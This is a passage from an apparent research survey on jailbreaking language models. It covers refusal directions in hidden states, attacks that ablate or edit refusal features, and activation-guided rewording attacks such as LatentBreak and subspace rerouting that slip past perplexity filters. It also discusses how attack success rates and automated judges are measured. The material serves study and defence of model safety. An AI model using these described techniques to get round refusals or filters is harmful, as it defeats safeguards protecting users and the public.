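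This is compatible with the original experiments. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is usually enough to stop refusals, but refusal could depend on several directions and still fail when one is removed. They described their paper as an existence proof and didn't rule out that removing a different direction would also work.

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because a request is incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly unrelated. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmless requests along with refusals of harmful ones. The choice of direction mainly changed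 how the model refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

Removing directions showed more of a difference. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more widely. Joad and colleagues conclude that different types of refusal share a core of features, and that each type also has features of its own.

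A single direction is usually enough to control safety refusals in the models tested, but it does not account for everything a model computes when it refuses.

### Predicting success from the hidden state

If jailbreaks work by moving a model away from refusal, how close it is to refusal before it answers should predict whether they succeed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They used the same 50 jailbreak prompts throughout and varied only the system prompt, which was either the default setting or one of five personality descriptions. None of the descriptions concerned safety, but the success rate ranged from 6% with an agreeable personality to 38% with an open one.

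Park and colleagues used the hidden state just before the reply to fit an axis separating successful from failed prompts. Across the six settings, the average position along this axis had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only six points and they fitted the axis on the same six settings. Given that fitting, we would expect a setting with more successes to sit further along the axis.

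A fairer test used role prompts shared online, such as "Math Teacher", that had not been used to fit the axis. The correlation fell to 0.61, which is still a clear relationship. Park and colleagues don't claim that position on the axis causes attacks to succeed, and they studied the relationship for only one model and one attack.

### The trade-off with usefulness

Hidden states make it possible to state more exactly the trade-off that Chen and colleagues describe between safety and usefulness. Let $Y$ be a direction in the final hidden state that leads from refusing to answering, and let $J$ contain the rates at which that state changes with the input vectors. Then $J^{\top}Y$ is the small change to the input that moves the model most efficiently towards answering. Let $P_U$ pick out the part of that change which would alter how harmful the input seems to the model. What remains is

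$$R = J^{\top}Y - P_U\,J^{\top}Y.$$

Chen and colleagues call $R$ a refusal-escape direction. To close off this route completely, training would have to make $R$ zero.

Their trade-off comes from a property of analytic functions, which are very smooth. If you know such a function exactly on a small region, you know it everywhere that the region connects to. So if the attention and feed-forward parts of a model must behave in one exact way around harmful inputs to make $R$ zero, that also fixes their behaviour around harmless inputs. If good answers to harmless questions need different behaviour, the model can't give those answers and also make $R$ zero.

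The argument rules out only a perfect fix. The function $\tanh(100x)$ is also analytic, yet it behaves almost exactly as required on both sides of zero. It is within a millionth of −1 at $x = -0.1$ and within a millionth of 1 at $x = 0.1$. Similarly, a model might make its escape directions too small to exploit while staying useful. The theorem doesn't establish how small they can get or what the model would lose in the process.

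### Do prose and gibberish act on the same features?

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct comparison, covering seven attacks on five models. In each model, the researchers identified the attention head that contributed most to refusing harmful requests and the one that contributed most to agreeing to harmless ones. The table shows the activity of these heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A refusal score of 1 matches the activity on plain harmful requests, and an agreement score of 1 matches the activity on harmless ones.

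| Prompt | How it is made | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Plain | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | Plain | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG | Gibberish suffix from a gradient search | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | Prose by another language model | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepInception | Fixed template of nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | Reworded request inside another task | 0.38 | 1.00 |
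| CodeChameleon | Request recast as code completion | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | Mutated hand-written templates | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN | Prose evolved from a hand-written prompt | 0.76 | 0.02 |

He et al. conclude that all the attacks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement, but their measurements vary by attack and model. GCG left this refusal head fully active and worked mainly on the agreement head, as did PAIR, whose prompts are readable. The fiction template almost eliminated the refusal head's activity. In Vicuna 7B, even ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon left the refusal head fully active.

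The GCG result seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix suppresses refusal. But they measured the whole refusal direction in a different model, and a single head can stay active while others change. The timing of the measurement also matters. In one AutoDAN example, Llama 2 first refused and then answered, so a measurement at the first token of the reply would have missed the change.

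Two other comparisons lack working GCG suffixes. Yeo and colleagues found that disguising a harmful request in innocent-looking language weakened the refusal features, by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama when the jailbreak succeeded and by 18% and 10% when it failed. Readable suffixes that presented the request as fiction or satire also weakened them. Yeo and colleagues used these suffixes because GCG didn't work on either model, so their experiment compares two kinds of prose. *HARC* (2026) places DAN, PAIR and an attack that uses code in different regions of a plane with harmfulness on one axis and refusal on the other. It finds that some jailbreaks mainly suppress harmfulness and others mainly suppress refusal, but it doesn't include GCG.

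*Understanding Jailbreak Success* provides evidence for a common mechanism. It computed how each type of jailbreak shifts the hidden state and tested whether the shift for one type could be used against another. According to a summary by He and colleagues, it found similar shifts across methods. Chen and colleagues also found similar patterns for GCG and four attacks that produce readable prompts. However, they defined the direction from refusing to answering separately for each pair of prompts, using the change that the jailbreak produced. Two attacks could therefore show the same pattern while acting on different features.

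The evidence so far suggests that a successful jailbreak usually makes the model's state more like the one for a harmless request by the time the model starts to answer. Some attacks do this by weakening refusal, others by strengthening agreement or hiding the harm. The best evidence of an effect specific to optimised suffixes is GCG's unusually strong influence on attention. The other differences don't neatly separate hand-written from optimised prompts, since on Llama 2 the readable prompts from PAIR affected the two heads almost exactly as GCG's gibberish did.

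## Attacks guided by hidden states

Once researchers could locate refusal in a model's hidden states, they could target it with two kinds of attack. The first changes the hidden states while the model runs, or edits the weights that produce them. The model then answers requests it would otherwise refuse, without a special prompt, but only someone who hosts the model can do this. The second leaves the model unchanged and uses its hidden states to choose the wording of a prompt, much as GCG uses the probability that the model's reply opens by agreeing. Only the second kind produces a jailbreak in the strict sense.

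### Editing the running model

Attackers first relied on prompts. In *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026) attribute the shift towards editing the model itself to the release of open weights, which gave attackers much finer control than prompts do.

The simplest edit removes the refusal direction. This gives every request the same value along that direction, although the hidden states of harmless requests normally vary along it. Nanfack and colleagues instead change the hidden states of harmful requests so that their average and spread match those of harmless ones. The table shows attack success rates on six models for the version that changes two layers.

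| Model | Unmodified | One direction removed | Average and spread matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 70.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.3% | 46.5% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 72.7% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 77.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.1% | 79.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.8% | 57.6% | 75.9% |

The stronger edit sometimes damaged the model. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 9.2 to 15.9, while removing one direction left perplexity unchanged. Some edits made Llama-2-13B repeat itself, yet the judge still counted much of the output as harmful. The tests used no system prompt, which probably helped the attack on Llama 2, whose default system prompt had greatly weakened the original method.

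In *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for a cleaner signal than the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They compared harmful requests that a model refused with jailbroken versions of the same requests that it answered, used a sparse autoencoder to pick out the features that differed, and edited the models using those features. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the edits succeeded 99.5% of the time on average across four open models, compared with 47.7% for GCG and 38.2% for removing the usual refusal direction. Matching the requests in pairs raised the 38.2% to 48.5% and the autoencoder alone raised it to 60.5%, so most of the gain came from combining the two.

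After a one-time preparation for each model, a request took 2.4 seconds, compared with roughly 340 for GCG. Success rates are harder to compare across papers. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single direction succeeded 17.1% of the time in tests by Zhou and colleagues and 72.7% of the time in tests by Nanfack and colleagues. Both groups used essentially the same method, so a gap that large must come mostly from how each group applied and tested it.

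### Why hidden states looked like a better guide for prompts

GCG's loss rewards a particular opening to the reply, which poorly predicts whether the rest will be useful. *AdvPrefix* reports hand labels for 800 replies that GCG obtained from four Llama and Gemma models, and about 90% were failures on each model. A measure of whether the model is inclined to refuse might guide the search better.

Successful suffixes also seem to do more than force an opening, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many raised the success rate even when the opening was already in place. However, replacing the standard opening with ones chosen for the model raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 16% to 70% without any use of hidden states.

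Researchers had another reason to change methods because perplexity filters easily caught GCG's suffixes. A program that scores a prompt by the hidden state it produces in the model can reword the request itself instead of adding a suffix.

Interpretability research had meanwhile given attackers a target, the refusal direction. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) point out that this makes the problem resemble the older one of fooling an image classifier. The attacker has to move an input across a boundary between two regions, but can move text only by changing tokens.

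*Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) found that a simple classifier could predict refusal from the hidden states in the early-to-middle layers of all three models tested, before they had produced any output. A program can therefore score a prompt for likely refusal after running only part of the model.

### Subspace rerouting

Subspace rerouting, a method from Winninger and colleagues, uses GCG's style of search with a different objective, which is to find a suffix that moves the hidden states into the region typical of requests the model accepts. In one version, a classifier trained on harmful and harmless requests defines that region, and another version uses the refusal direction.

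| Model | Plain request | GCG | Guided by classifier | Guided by refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 6% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 53% | 84% | 54% |

Because the searches are so similar, the large gains on the two Llama models are good evidence that the target matters. The fastest attacks took 14 seconds on Llama-3.2-1B. But these models have at most 3 billion parameters, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain on larger ones.

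The difference between the last two columns is puzzling because the classifier and the refusal direction define nearly the same boundary. Winninger and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor loss for the second version. A third version targeted the attention heads that seemed most responsible for refusal. Shrinking these heads' output succeeded only 14% to 34% of the time on the Llama and Gemma models, with several attempts per request. Drawing their attention away from the harmful words, as successful GCG suffixes do, worked slightly less well. Apparently, a good description of how existing suffixes work isn't necessarily a good objective for finding new ones.

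Hidden states can mislead a search too. The requests used to train the classifiers were mostly about hacking, and many of the resulting prompts made a model start discussing bombs and then write a Python class named "Bomb". The classifier accepted these prompts, but the output was useless to the attacker, much like GCG's Perl tutorial.

For the attack to work, a change to the hidden state early in the model must also persist through the later layers. When the search targeted a single middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B, it succeeded at that layer, but the later layers moved the state back and the model refused every time. About a third of the short suffixes for this model were coherent text, although the search did not reward readability.

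### LatentBreak

LatentBreak, published in October 2025, adds no suffix at all. It rewords the request, replacing individual words with others of similar meaning, and prefers wordings that bring the hidden state closer to the average for harmless requests. If $h(p)$ is the hidden state for prompt $p$ at a chosen layer and $\mu$ is that average, the search tries to reduce

$$d(p) = \lVert h(p) - \mu \rVert.$$

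In the earlier example with two numbers, the harmless average was (1, 1) and the harmful average was (4, 5), so they were 5 apart. A new wording with a hidden state of (3, 3) would reduce the distance to the harmless average to 2.8. A separate language model checks that each change keeps the intent of the original request. The objective does not specify how the reply should begin.

The researchers tested LatentBreak on 159 HarmBench requests and 13 open models, three of which had extra defences. R2D2 was trained against automatic attacks, and the other two had circuit breakers, which interrupt the model's processing when harmful content appears.

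The main filter used a sliding window of ten tokens. The researchers set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts (three of 600). The "template" column gives results for an attack that combines a long hand-written template with a searched suffix.

| Model | Plain request | GCG | Template and suffix | AutoDAN | LatentBreak | LatentBreak after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
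| Mistral-7B | 17.0% | 79.9% | 88.1% | 94.3% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 32.7% | 57.9% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 91.2% | 0.6% | 28.3% | 23.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9.4% | 25.2% | 81.8% | 12.6% | 61.6% | 57.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.0% | 89.9% | 84.9% | 89.3% | 74.8% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 8.8% | 13.8% | 69.8% | 32.7% | 59.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 43.4% | 79.3% | 82.4% | 61.6% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
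| gpt-oss-20b | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.3% | 35.9% | 47.8% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 40.3% | 94.3% | 78.6% | 54.7% | 54.1% |
| R2D2 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 8.8% | 22.0% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 23.9% | 18.2% |

With the filter in place, the success rates of GCG and AutoDAN fell to zero on every model, and the template attack's never exceeded 3.1%. On Mistral-7B, GCG fell from 79.9% to zero, while LatentBreak still succeeded 71.1% of the time. LatentBreak's prompts contained little for the filter to detect, and on 12 of the 13 models they were only 6% to 33% longer than the original request. GCG roughly doubled the length, and AutoDAN's prompts were 37 to 77 times as long as the request.

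When no filter was used, the template attack beat LatentBreak on eight of the ten models without extra defences. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 28.3% for LatentBreak. LatentBreak also did poorly on Llama-2-7B, gpt-oss-20b and the version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, though the rival attacks in the table never succeeded on the last two. Some of LatentBreak's successes were on requests that needed no attack, since Qwen-7B answered 43.4% of the requests when asked plainly. Repeated runs in the same paper gave lower unfiltered rates for two models, 19.5% for Llama-3-8B and 49.1% for Phi-3-mini, and the paper does not explain the difference.

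### How fair the comparison was

The researchers ran the rival attacks with default settings or reused published HarmBench results, without adapting any of them to the filter. This shows that the filter stops the unadapted attacks, but an attacker who knew about it would look for prompts that pass it. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted GCG and a similar template attack to their own filter, the attacks' success rates fell by only a few percentage points. Their filter was milder, so the same might not be possible here, and in 2023 Jain and colleagues tried to adapt GCG to a windowed filter and failed. Still, the zero success rates probably underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

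LatentBreak's objective includes no perplexity term, so it wasn't explicitly optimised against the filter either. But unlike GCG and the template attack, it was designed to avoid suffixes and templates.

The choice of filter matters as much. The researchers compared 13 models for calculating perplexity and chose the one that caught the attacks best overall, a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. With most of the other models, AutoDAN would have kept an average success rate of 22% to 29%, and the template attack 18% or more. LatentBreak's average stayed between 37% and 42% whichever model was used.

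A filter that averaged perplexity over the whole prompt reversed the result on several models. It let through every successful AutoDAN and template prompt, because the long, fluent template offset any high-perplexity passage in the average. LatentBreak's prompts were too short to benefit from this. On Llama-3-8B, LatentBreak's success rate fell to 10.7%, while the template attack's stayed at 91.2%. On Gemma-7B, the filter blocked all of LatentBreak's successful prompts, but it also blocked every plain request that the model would have answered.

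The windowed filter also weakened PAIR and TAP, even though their prompts are readable. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR's success rate fell from 66.0% to 18.9% and TAP's from 70.0% to 14.5%. On R2D2, PAIR had a much higher success rate than LatentBreak without the filter (57.2% against 22.0%), but both scored 20.7% with it. In Boreiko and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a filter had not reduced PAIR's success rate. A prompt can be fluent overall and still contain a few words that a particular filter scores as unlikely.

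### Did the hidden states help?

The filter comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signal, because LatentBreak differs from GCG in both the text it changes and the signal it follows. A separate experiment in *LatentBreak* tested a variant that made the same kind of word changes but chose them by the probability that the model would begin its reply by agreeing, as GCG does. On 50 AdvBench requests, the variant succeeded 8% of the time on Gemma-7B, compared with 54% for LatentBreak. Across seven models, the variant averaged 17% and LatentBreak 49%, compared with 9% for plain requests.

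This is the strongest evidence that hidden states are a useful guide for rewording, but it probably overstates the benefit. The researchers chose which layer to read for each model partly by the attack's success rate on 50 AdvBench requests. These may well have been the same requests used in the test, in which case LatentBreak could have been tuned to them. The variant also aimed for the standard opening, which *AdvPrefix* had already shown to be a poor choice for some models. Better openings might have narrowed the gap.

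It's also unclear why LatentBreak works when it does. The researchers plotted the hidden states of successful prompts for Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. GCG, AutoDAN and the template attack had moved these states into compact clusters near the harmless requests, although none of these attacks uses hidden states. LatentBreak does use them, but had barely moved them. The plots show only two dimensions and the researchers call the analysis preliminary, but the results suggest that getting close to the harmless average doesn't determine whether a prompt succeeds.

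Rewording can also change the request. In one published example about forging a medical prescription, the printed part of the reply mostly describes what a genuine prescription contains. Having a language model check that the intent is unchanged makes this less likely, but the model can miss important changes.

### Rewording compared with editing

*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) tested an edit that removes several refusal directions at once. The paper's scores for GCG and the template attack match those in the LatentBreak paper on the models they share, so the two sets of results are reasonably comparable. Comparing them can help show how much an attacker loses by having to change the hidden states through words instead of directly.

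| Model | LatentBreak, no filter | Several directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.7% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.3% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 87.4% | 88.1% |

There was almost nothing to gain from editing on Qwen-7B, but on the two Llama models editing succeeded far more often. Editing had the advantage of using the best number of directions for each model, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

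The limit may lie in LatentBreak's restricted wording rather than in text itself. Winninger and colleagues compared suffixes that could contain any tokens with direct edits to the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B. Both moved the states away from refusal, but the states drifted back in the layers after a direct edit, while the effect of the suffix persisted. The edited states were unlike any that ordinary prompts produced, and the researchers think later layers may partly correct such values. So at least on a very small model, text can do about as much as direct editing, and its effect is more stable.

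### Representation hijacking

*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) used hidden states to explain an attack rather than to search for one. The attack, called Doublespeak, uses context to make a harmless word stand for a harmful one. It needs no optimisation or access to the model's internals.

Yona and colleagues translated the hidden states of the harmless word back into text at each layer of Llama-3-8B. The word kept its ordinary meaning in the early layers and took on the harmful one in later layers. The refusal direction worked best at a layer before this change. They suggest that the model checks for harm too early, while the word still has its ordinary meaning, or that the word's state ends up as a mixture of both meanings, harmful enough to produce an answer but not to trigger a refusal. The measurements come from 29 requests on which the attack worked,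 and they don't show which explanation is right. A comparison with failed attempts would have been more informative.

The attack scored 75% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 28% for asking directly. Among closed models, it scored 31% on GPT-4o, 15% on o1 and 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures average a graded score for each reply, so they aren't the share of requests that fully succeeded. Yona and colleagues had simplified each request to a single harmful idea, which may have made some requests milder.

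Transferred GCG suffixes did worse than Doublespeak on the same closed models, scoring 6% or less. But PAIR scored 62% on GPT-4o, and an attack that scrambles the text of the request scored 98%. Doublespeak is therefore more interesting for what it shows about the timing of refusal than for its success rate. It rarely worked on the smallest models, apparently because they couldn't follow the implied meaning, just as GPT-3.5 had been too weak to read Base64.

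### Access and transfer

Attacks that use hidden states to choose prompts require access to some model's weights. An attacker who has the target model's weights has little reason to search for a prompt, because editing the model usually works at least as well and applies to every request. To such an attacker, these prompts would matter mainly if they also worked on closed models, and there is little evidence that they do. The LatentBreak paper leaves transfer for future work.

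The most encouraging results for an attacker are in *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its method, AGILE, has one language model rephrase the request and then makes small edits guided by the target's hidden states. AGILE succeeded on 68.5% to 89% of HarmBench requests across six open models, and a perplexity filter lowered its success rate by only three percentage points. The success rate of prompts built on Llama-3-8B fell by at most eight points on the other five models. These prompts also beat most rival attacks on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, though not on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

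However, Wang and colleagues found that most of AGILE's success came from the rephrasing, and that the edits guided by hidden states added less. Rephrasing needs no access to the target and resembles what PAIR does, so it could also account for most of the transfer. Wang and colleagues didn't report how well the rephrased prompts transferred without the edits, a comparison that would settle the question.

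Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using hidden states only to select prompts. They used the internal features of Llama-2-7B to choose from a fixed pool of rewordings, then tried the chosen prompts on the two larger Llama 2 models without looking inside those models. The prompts succeeded 54.9% of the time on average, compared with 44.2% for prompts chosen by whether they had worked on the small model and 22.5% for prompts chosen at random. The hidden states therefore contained some information that the small model's replies did not, but all three models come from the same family and probably learned to refuse from much the same data.

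## What attack success rates measure

Zhou and colleagues' transfer test is informative because one team compared all the prompts under the same conditions, which is rarely true of comparisons between papers. Published rates for GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 range from 23.7%, measured by Beetham and colleagues, to 65.5%, measured by Li and colleagues, although the attack and the model were nominally the same. A new method that scored 50% would therefore appear much better than GCG or worse than it, depending on which figure was used.

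A success rate depends on the number of attempts, the judge, the attack's settings, the list of requests and the target model. Papers differ on all of these, so listing their headline figures by date doesn't show how attacks have progressed.

### The arithmetic of attempts

Many papers count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt independently has a chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

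$$P = 1 - (1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$, at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, because $0.99^{90}$ is about 0.40. With 392 attempts the figure rises to 98%, although the attack itself is no better.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Generation exploitation, a 2023 attack that only changes how a model picks its tokens, had a reported success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG. But GCG got only one reply per request, while generation exploitation got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

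When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose as the output became more random. This is possible because the single-reply rate is an average, which doesn't show how success is spread over requests. Suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never the other 80. Its rate is 20% however often the attacker tries. If it instead has a 20% chance of answering each request on each attempt, the rate is still 20% after one attempt but 89% after ten.

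Repeating a plain request can therefore work about as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 50 times each with very random output, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The requests came from a study by Chu and colleagues, in which the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about the same number of attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the exact gap means little. Still, an attack scored by its best attempt should at least have to beat the plain request repeated as many times, and few papers report that baseline.

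The formula fits less well for attacks such as PAIR, whose attempts aren't independent of each other. Counting replies also leaves out the work needed to produce each prompt, which is considerable for GCG.

### Willing but useless answers

The simplest judge searches the reply for refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Others ask a language model whether the reply answers the question, how harmful it is, or whether it breaks a particular company's policy. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found all of these methods in well-known attack papers.

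*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed how misleading the simple check can be. Yong and colleagues had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed the start of an alarming reply. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, read the full replies and found that most were vacuous or incoherent.

Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has a language model record whether a reply refuses and rate how specific and how convincing it is. The ratings run from 1 to 5, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the score is

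$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A reply that doesn't refuse and is rated 4 for specificity (0.75) and 2 for convincingness (0.25) scores 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that complies but has no useful content.

Souly and colleagues paid five people to label 1,361 replies and compared those labels with scores from automatic judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, and the judge from the PAIR paper by 0.15. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, had an error of about 0.01.

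Jailbreaks that are better at preventing refusals also tend to make answers worse. Souly and colleagues found this in two tests. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals, so any drop in score had to come from the quality of the answer. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. A judge that checks only for refusals does not measure this loss of quality.

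*HarmBench* (2024) focused more on making results comparable than on the quality of answers. It ran 18 attacks on 33 models, with the same requests and the same classifier as judge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes requests that go beyond plain questions, including some set in a realistic context and some about copyright or images. HarmBench's classifier did almost as well as StrongREJECT in Souly and colleagues' test. But using the same requests and judge doesn't standardise how many attempts an attack gets or how its developers tune it.

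### How well the judges agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) tested six judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. All the judges that needed a general-purpose language model used the same one. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set of 400 replies, followed by StrongREJECT at 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier at 88.3%.

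The second set is harder because it contains no outright refusals. People labelled only 73 of its 330 replies as successes, so a judge that always answered "failure" would be right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures.

Huang and colleagues built this set and tested judges on it, mostly with GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. The success rate was 22% by the human labels. The published figures imply that the judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark would report a rate of about 92%, and StrongREJECT's judge about 8%.

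StrongREJECT's F1 score was 37.5% in Huang and colleagues' test and 85.0% in Mu's later one. F1 combines the share of real successes that a judge finds with the share of its claimed successes that are real. Both tests used the same scoring method, so the difference probably comes mostly from the model that applied it. A paper that cites StrongREJECT's original validation but uses a different model hasn't shown that its own judge is accurate.

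A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the test set. Meta's classifier Llama Guard reached an F1 of 90% in tests by Xu and colleagues, but on Huang and colleagues' 330 replies, a judge that combined Llama Guard with a keyword check found none of the successful attacks. Judges may also do better on data from their own papers, and each of Mu's two datasets came from a paper that proposed one of the six judges. But JailMeter, which reached 97.3% accuracy in its own paper, scored below both JADES and StrongREJECT on its own data.

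Judges' errors don't cancel out when researchers compare two models or two attacks. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the measured rate is on average

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures for one model, it measures 60%. If it accepts 76% and 16% for the other, it measures 46%. The models then look 14 points apart when they are equally safe.

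Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that gibberish suffixes may cause a model to make things up, and common judges often misclassify such replies as real answers. This would inflate the success rates of attacks like GCG relative to attacks that use readable prompts.

### Eight attacks and three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues show how much the choice of judge changes the ranking of attacks. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and scored the results with three judges. The first, a keyword judge, searched for refusal phrases. The second was a classifier that its developers had trained on human preferences between answers. The third was the language model Qwen3-30B, which followed StrongREJECT's instructions, and a reply had to score above 0.5 to count as a success. The table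 averages results across the three target models.

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
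| Low-resource translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| **Average of the eight** | **68.3%** | **20.0%** | **26.8%** |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, ranked first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the replies from Vicuna that the classifier's scoring model had selected. In 31 of 50 cases, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

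The order of the three best-known automatic attacks, all from 2023, also reverses with the scoring method. When scored by keywords, PAIR beats GCG and GCG narrowly beats AutoDAN. Under StrongREJECT's instructions, AutoDAN comes first and PAIR last. A reader could therefore use this one experiment to argue either that language-model attackers were a large advance on gradient search or that they were a step back.

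The classifier also differs from the other judges in more than overall strictness. It counted none of DeepInception's results as successes, perhaps because it handles fiction badly, while the third judge counted more than a third of them.

The scores in the third column may also be unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues never checked their version of the StrongREJECT judge against human labels, and the Qwen model they used as the judge also wrote the persuasive prompts and helped to guide PAIR. On Vicuna, it gave persuasive prompts the maximum score for all 50 requests, which seems too good for a model that small. Persuasion's first place is therefore less well supported than the sharp drop for translation, where reading the replies confirmed that many were useless.

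The attacks also got different numbers of replies per request. GCG and AutoDAN each got one final reply, persuasion got the best of five, PAIR got up to nine while it searched, and repeated rewriting got up to 25. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once and don't claim statistical significance.

Two of the attacks on Vicuna swapped rank when their budgets changed. Under the original rules, rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception 32%. Rewriting fell to 16% when cut from five separate searches to one, and DeepInception rose to 66% when given five replies instead of one. Rewriting lost its alternative starting points as well as most of its replies, so the number of attempts alone may not explain the reversal.

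Another test used no jailbreak. Llama 2 had refused all 50 plain requests when asked each one once. When asked each one 100 times, with the default settings of a popular program for running models, it gave every request at least one reply without a refusal phrase. The classifier counted 80% of the requests as successes, and the StrongREJECT-style judge counted 50%.

Some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request, and repeated attempts give a judge many chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failures would report success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if no attempt had worked. Nguyen and colleagues therefore do not settle how much of the increase in successes came from harmful answers that training had made rare, and how much from nonsense that the judge wrongly accepted. When they read the replies themselves, they estimated a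 success rate of about 42%. This check was informal and had no written criteria, but it suggests that many of the successes were real.

### One attack, many settings

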